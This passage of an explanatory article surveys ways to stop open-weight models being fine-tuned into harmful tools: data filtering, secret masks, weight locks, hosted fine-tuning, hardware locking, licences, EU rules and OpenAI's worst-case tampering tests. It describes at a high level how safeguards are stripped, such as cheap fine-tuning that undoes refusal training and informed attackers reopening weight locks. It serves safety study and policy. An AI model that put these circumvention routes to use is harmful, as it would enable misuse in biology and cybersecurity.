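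Maiwald and colleagues also measured recovery in protein language models, which predict missing parts of proteins much as other language models predict words. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, with a much smaller loss on other proteins. Fine-tuning the largest model, which has 3 billion weights, cost between $47 and $79.

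Recovery took more computation in larger models, with the largest needing between 32 and 83 times as much as one with 150 million weights. Most of that increase comes from its size, since a model with 20 times as many weights needs about 20 times as much computation for each token. The largest model also needed perhaps 2 to 4 times as many training tokens. The extra tokens are some evidence that filtering works better in larger models, but the holder still needs little computation to recover the knowledge.

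All these prices assume that the holder has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining it may be the main obstacle. They suggest that a good fine-tuning dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Creating WMDP and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble than WMDP's harmless substitutes. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, say it is unclear how much of an obstacle data will be.

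How hard it is to obtain the missing knowledge probably depends on the subject. Collecting public papers takes some effort but little money, while a holder of the weights may be unable to afford knowledge that is mostly unwritten or secret. Filtering also gathers the hazardous documents in one place, which could help an attacker if the collection became public. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release their collection.

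### Supplying the knowledge in a prompt

Someone who holds the weights may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt with each question. The filtered models answered well, using facts they had not learned in training.

Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, so it complements filtering, but someone who has the weights can remove it by fine-tuning. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt.

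This weakness matters less if the holder has to find the right passage first. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the information could read it without a model. But a model that does the searching could save a novice a lot of work. Human experts search more effectively than novices in their own field, so a model trained without the hazardous knowledge may also search badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

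One reader of O'Brien's summary raised a different objection, that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge from general science. Preventing that would mean removing much of the model's chemistry and physics, or weakening its reasoning. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are too weak to show whether a capable model could do this, and the objection becomes more serious as models improve at reasoning. It applies most to knowledge that follows from general principles, and least to results that people could learn only by experiment.

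Filtering also does little to change how a model behaves. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to give technical help, but not to be rude or agree to a harmful request. A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests therefore still needs refusal training, which someone who has the weights can undo.

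## Keeping control with keys, hosting, hardware and law

The defences described so far treat everyone who downloads a model alike. A developer who wants to let a hospital fine-tune a model, but prevent strangers from doing so, needs something like Java's `permits` clause, which names the classes that may extend a sealed class. But nothing forces software on a holder's machine to check such a list before training begins, so the developer must either make the weights respond differently to approved parties or withhold something that fine-tuning requires.

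### A secret mask

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, tried the first approach. Their secret is a mask, a list with a 1 or a 0 for every weight in the model. Private mask pretraining has three stages:

1. Train the model briefly and mark the 70% of weights with the largest gradients. Stop when the selection hardly changes from one step to the next.
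2. Carry out pretraining, but update only the marked weights. The other 30% keep their random starting values, although the model still uses them in its calculations.
3. Publish all the weights and keep the mask secret.

Wang and colleagues call the marked weights a sparse subnetwork, though at this setting they make up most of the model. If m is the mask and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, the update rule becomes

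θ ← θ − η m ⊙ ∇L(θ)

An approved customer receives m and fine-tunes with the same rule. Everyone else has to use the ordinary rule, which also changes weights that pretraining never adjusted. Wang and colleagues expect the loss to curve sharply in those directions, making ordinary fine-tuning unstable.

A model with two weights shows how this might work. Let the loss be

ℓ(u, v) = ½(u − 1)² + 50(v − 1)²

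and suppose the mask covers only u, while v stays at 0. Pretraining brings u to 1 and leaves a loss of 50. If a holder without the mask now trains at a learning rate of 0.03, v jumps from 0 to 3 and the loss rises to 200. But at a rate of 0.001, v moves to 0.1 and the loss falls to 40.5.

The second case is a problem for the theory because a sufficiently small step without the mask improves the pretraining loss, whereas Wang and colleagues state that it makes the loss worse. In their proof sketch, they acknowledge that the term that matters most for small steps "has no guaranteed sign". The argument for the method therefore depends on experiments.

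They trained two small models from scratch, with and without the mask, and then fine-tuned them in the ordinary way on a collection of language tasks. These are some of the scores for the larger model, which has about 1.1 billion weights:

| Task | Ordinary model, before and after | Masked model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 50.7%, 83.1% | 50.8%, 76.0% |
| Are two questions duplicates? | 36.8%, 86.5% | 38.7%, 78.2% |
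| Does one sentence follow from another? | 36.8%, 71.2% | 32.8%, 59.5% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 50.6%, 79.4% | 50.7%, 63.8% |

The masked model still gained 25 points on film reviews, compared with 32 for the ordinary model, but on two other tasks it ended below where it had started. Masking might inconvenience a competitor who wants to build a product on the model, but it is a weak barrier to misuse, and none of the tasks tested was harmful.

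The experiments also provide little evidence about whether masking preserves a model's abilities. The larger model was pretrained on about 164 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in *Deep Ignorance*. Before fine-tuning, both versions did no better than chance on several tasks, so there was little ability for masking to reduce.

The damage also affects approved customers. Wang and colleagues say that fine-tuning with the mask only partly makes up for it, though the results were generally better than without the mask.

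Wang and colleagues tried three common learning rates and different lengths of training, and the gap between the masked and ordinary models remained. They did not test a holder who adapts to the defence by trying to find the mask or work around it. They argue that gradients wouldn't reveal the mask, because the marked and unmarked weights have gradients of overlapping sizes. But they assume that the holder doesn't know what share of the weights the mask covers, and their plot omits the smallest gradients, so it doesn't show the full extent of the overlap.

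Even a perfectly hidden mask would be awkward to manage. Every approved customer needs the same one, and if one customer leaks it, the developer can't change it in copies that people have already downloaded. The mask also doesn't limit what an approved customer trains the model to do.

### Locking a genomic model

SpecDef, the defence that makes a model collapse during fine-tuning, could serve as a different kind of lock if a developer published the altered weights and gave the originals to approved parties. Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking*, tested the lock on Evo-1, a model of DNA sequences. Developers of such models commonly leave the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of the training data, and the lock is meant to stop others from adding them by fine-tuning.

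The lock stopped attackers who used standard methods. Ordinary full fine-tuning made the model worse on two of three virology tests, and training an adapter did not improve it. But an informed attacker recovered ability on one of the tests using more compute, as expected from the limit theorem.

Someone who knows how this lock works can open it with some extra computing and no secret from the developer. It therefore stops only unskilled holders, which makes it a poor way to restrict access to approved ones.

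### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

With hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads training examples and the developer runs the training. The customer then sends requests to the model through an API and never receives the weights. The developer can turn away a customer, reject a dataset, or test the finished model and refuse to deploy it. Hosted fine-tuning is the closest match to a `permits` clause because the customer can't replace the program that performs the check, just as they couldn't if a Java library ran on someone else's server.

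The developer still has to recognise a harmful job. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten adversarial examples compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20. Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful data as an open problem. However, a developer who misses a harmful job can still monitor the resulting model and shut it down.

Casper and colleagues also see hosted fine-tuning as a possible trial before an open release. The developer would leave the training data largely unrestricted to see what people try to do, and customers would have little reason to disguise their data. The developer could then improve the safeguards before publishing the weights. A patient attacker could avoid revealing anything by waiting for the release.

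Offering a model only as a hosted service removes much of what makes open weights attractive. The hospital would have to send its patient records to another company, and it would lose its customised model if that company closed the service. Gomes similarly argues that cheap access to a hosted model doesn't make a country independent, because its data still passes through a foreign provider.

He also argues that restrictions push people towards unsupervised tools, citing a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that people get around workplace bans, but it is only indirect evidence about what they would do if fewer developers published weights.

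### Weights that run only on approved hardware

A developer can also distribute encrypted weights and control where they can be decrypted. In a typical design, a secure chip signs a statement of which software it is running, a process called attestation. A key server sends the decryption key only if that software is on an approved list. The chip then decrypts the weights in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read. If the approved software includes a fine-tuning program, that program can reject jobs, and the owner can't replace it.

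Casper and colleagues discuss this arrangement, which they call hardware locking, along with two others that also keep part of the control with the developer. Hosted fine-tuning is included for comparison:

| Arrangement | Who performs the check | What the user holds | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | The developer | An account | Private data, independence, access to the weights |
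| Hardware locking | The chip and the key server | Encrypted weights | Choice of hardware and software, inspection of the weights |
| Split deployment | The developer's server | Some of the weights | Offline use, some speed |
| Homomorphic encryption | The developer, who encrypts each input | Encrypted weights | Independence, inspection of the weights |

In split deployment, some of the model's layers run on the user's machine and the rest run on the developer's server. The two machines have to communicate for every token of an answer, which slows the model down. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the layers on the server. This is easy when the hidden portion is small, but researchers don't yet know how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or the share that is hidden.

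Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The user could run the whole encrypted model, but only on inputs that the developer had encrypted. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

Hardware locking works at larger scales, but it requires specialised chips that smaller developers may not be able to afford. Casper and colleagues don't count any of these arrangements as an open-weight release, because the user can't run the full model independently. They consider the arrangements temporary steps towards such a release, which would end the developer's control.

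Gomes hopes to avoid that choice. He proposes letting weights circulate widely while chips report what they are running, with limits on how much computing anyone can do without such reports. He acknowledges that it would be hard to deal with older hardware, run attestation at scale and protect civil liberties. Smuggling is another problem. He describes a network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips in about eight months.

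Gomes's proposal seems better suited to large training runs than to fine-tuning. Reversing a safeguard can take so little computing that a limit low enough to prevent it would also restrict much ordinary work. Many smaller models already run on consumer hardware, as he points out, and their weights are not encrypted.

### Licences

A licence legally restricts what people may do with published weights. For example, a developer can forbid anyone to use them to develop weapons, or allow only certain companies to fine-tune them. If someone breaches the licence, the developer has to discover the breach, identify who is responsible and go to court. A company with customers and a reputation has much more reason to comply than an anonymous attacker does.

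Breaches can be hard to discover because a fine-tuned model doesn't necessarily come with a record of its origin. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that compare two sets of weights to determine whether they were trained independently. One comparison takes little compute, but mapping all the models on Hugging Face would require millions of them, and current methods struggle with models merged from several others. A developer can also put a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into the weights, but common changes such as fine-tuning and quantization can make it undetectable. None of these methods helps if the holder never shares the modified model.

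European law gives developers a reason not to restrict derivation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and share information with companies that build on their models. Open-source models are exempt from these duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. According to the European Commission's guidelines (2025), the exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, so a licence that allowed only approved people to modify it would not qualify. The licence may still prohibit specific uses that would seriously endanger public safety, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups.

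### The EU's rules for people who modify models

A company that modifies somebody else's model can become the provider of the new version and take on a provider's duties. The Commission reserves this for modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test compares the computing used for the modification with the computing used to train the original:

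C_modification > ⅓ × C_original

If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the new version.

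Few modifications come close to this threshold. The fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would have needed to be about 600 times as long to reach it.

Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications need little computing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a benefit, because it spares most people who adapt models from extra duties. The hospital is better off without them. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger, and a rule that relies on it will miss someone who removes a model's safeguards with very little. The broader test of a significant change in systemic risk might still cover this case. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

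A lower threshold would still miss a criminal who modifies a model at home and shows it to nobody. That person isn't a provider, because a provider places a model on the EU market, which the Act defines in terms of commercial supply. Other laws may apply. Gomes lists product liability for companies that deploy modified models and criminal liability for people who cause foreseeable harm. These laws mostly take effect after the harm, though the risk of a lawsuit may make a company more careful beforehand.

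The European Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also have a model recalled, though this would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

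The rules may change further. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The one-third test comes from guidelines issued before the amendment, and the Commission said at the time that its approach might change as people use more computing to modify models.

### Testing the worst version before release

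A developer can also assume that somebody will remove the safeguards and ask whether the model would still be safe enough to publish. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They took the role of a skilled group of attackers that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they made versions of the model that no longer refused requests and were as capable as they could make them in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI has not released these versions.

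After further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The decision therefore depended on what the model could do without its refusals, and OpenAI asked two questions about that.

One question was whether the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b would reach the level OpenAI calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below that level. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two were about equal on average. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and the model did no better than o3. On the hardest exercises, which simulate whole computer networks,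 every model scored 0% without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either subject.

The other question was whether releasing the model would give attackers much that they couldn't already get from other open models. In SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as released. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do in biology, and OpenAI released the model.

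This comparison probably exaggerated the added risk, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the competing models the same harmful training. But they may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do. They list several ways a real attacker might do better, such as collecting more specialised data or building better tools around the model. Their tests also relied mostly on harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks.

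The study also gives some evidence about filtering, because OpenAI had removed some hazardous text from the pretraining data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without these cuts. Halving a dataset leaves a lot to learn from, so this result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter removed nearly everything on the subject.

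Comparing each release only with existing models can let risk build up in small steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability and that 80 would be unacceptable. If every new release scores only 3 points higher than the last, no step looks large, but the tenth release reaches 80. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well.

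Testing the worst version works well as long as the results are reassuring. It doesn't depend on any safeguard surviving, and the hospital can still fine-tune the published model. But the developer can't take back the weights if someone later finds a better way to bring out dangerous abilities. Wallace and colleagues also expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High level. A developer would then have to keep such a model private or find a safeguard that withstands tampering. The researchers say future releases may need methods that prevent harmful fine-tuning, including TAR.

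Few developers publish tests of this kind. For each of ten leading organisations, Casper and colleagues looked at the most downloaded model released between January and October 2025. Six of the ten developers wrote at least briefly about selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI reported how its model behaved after deliberate tampering. The others may have run such tests without publishing them.
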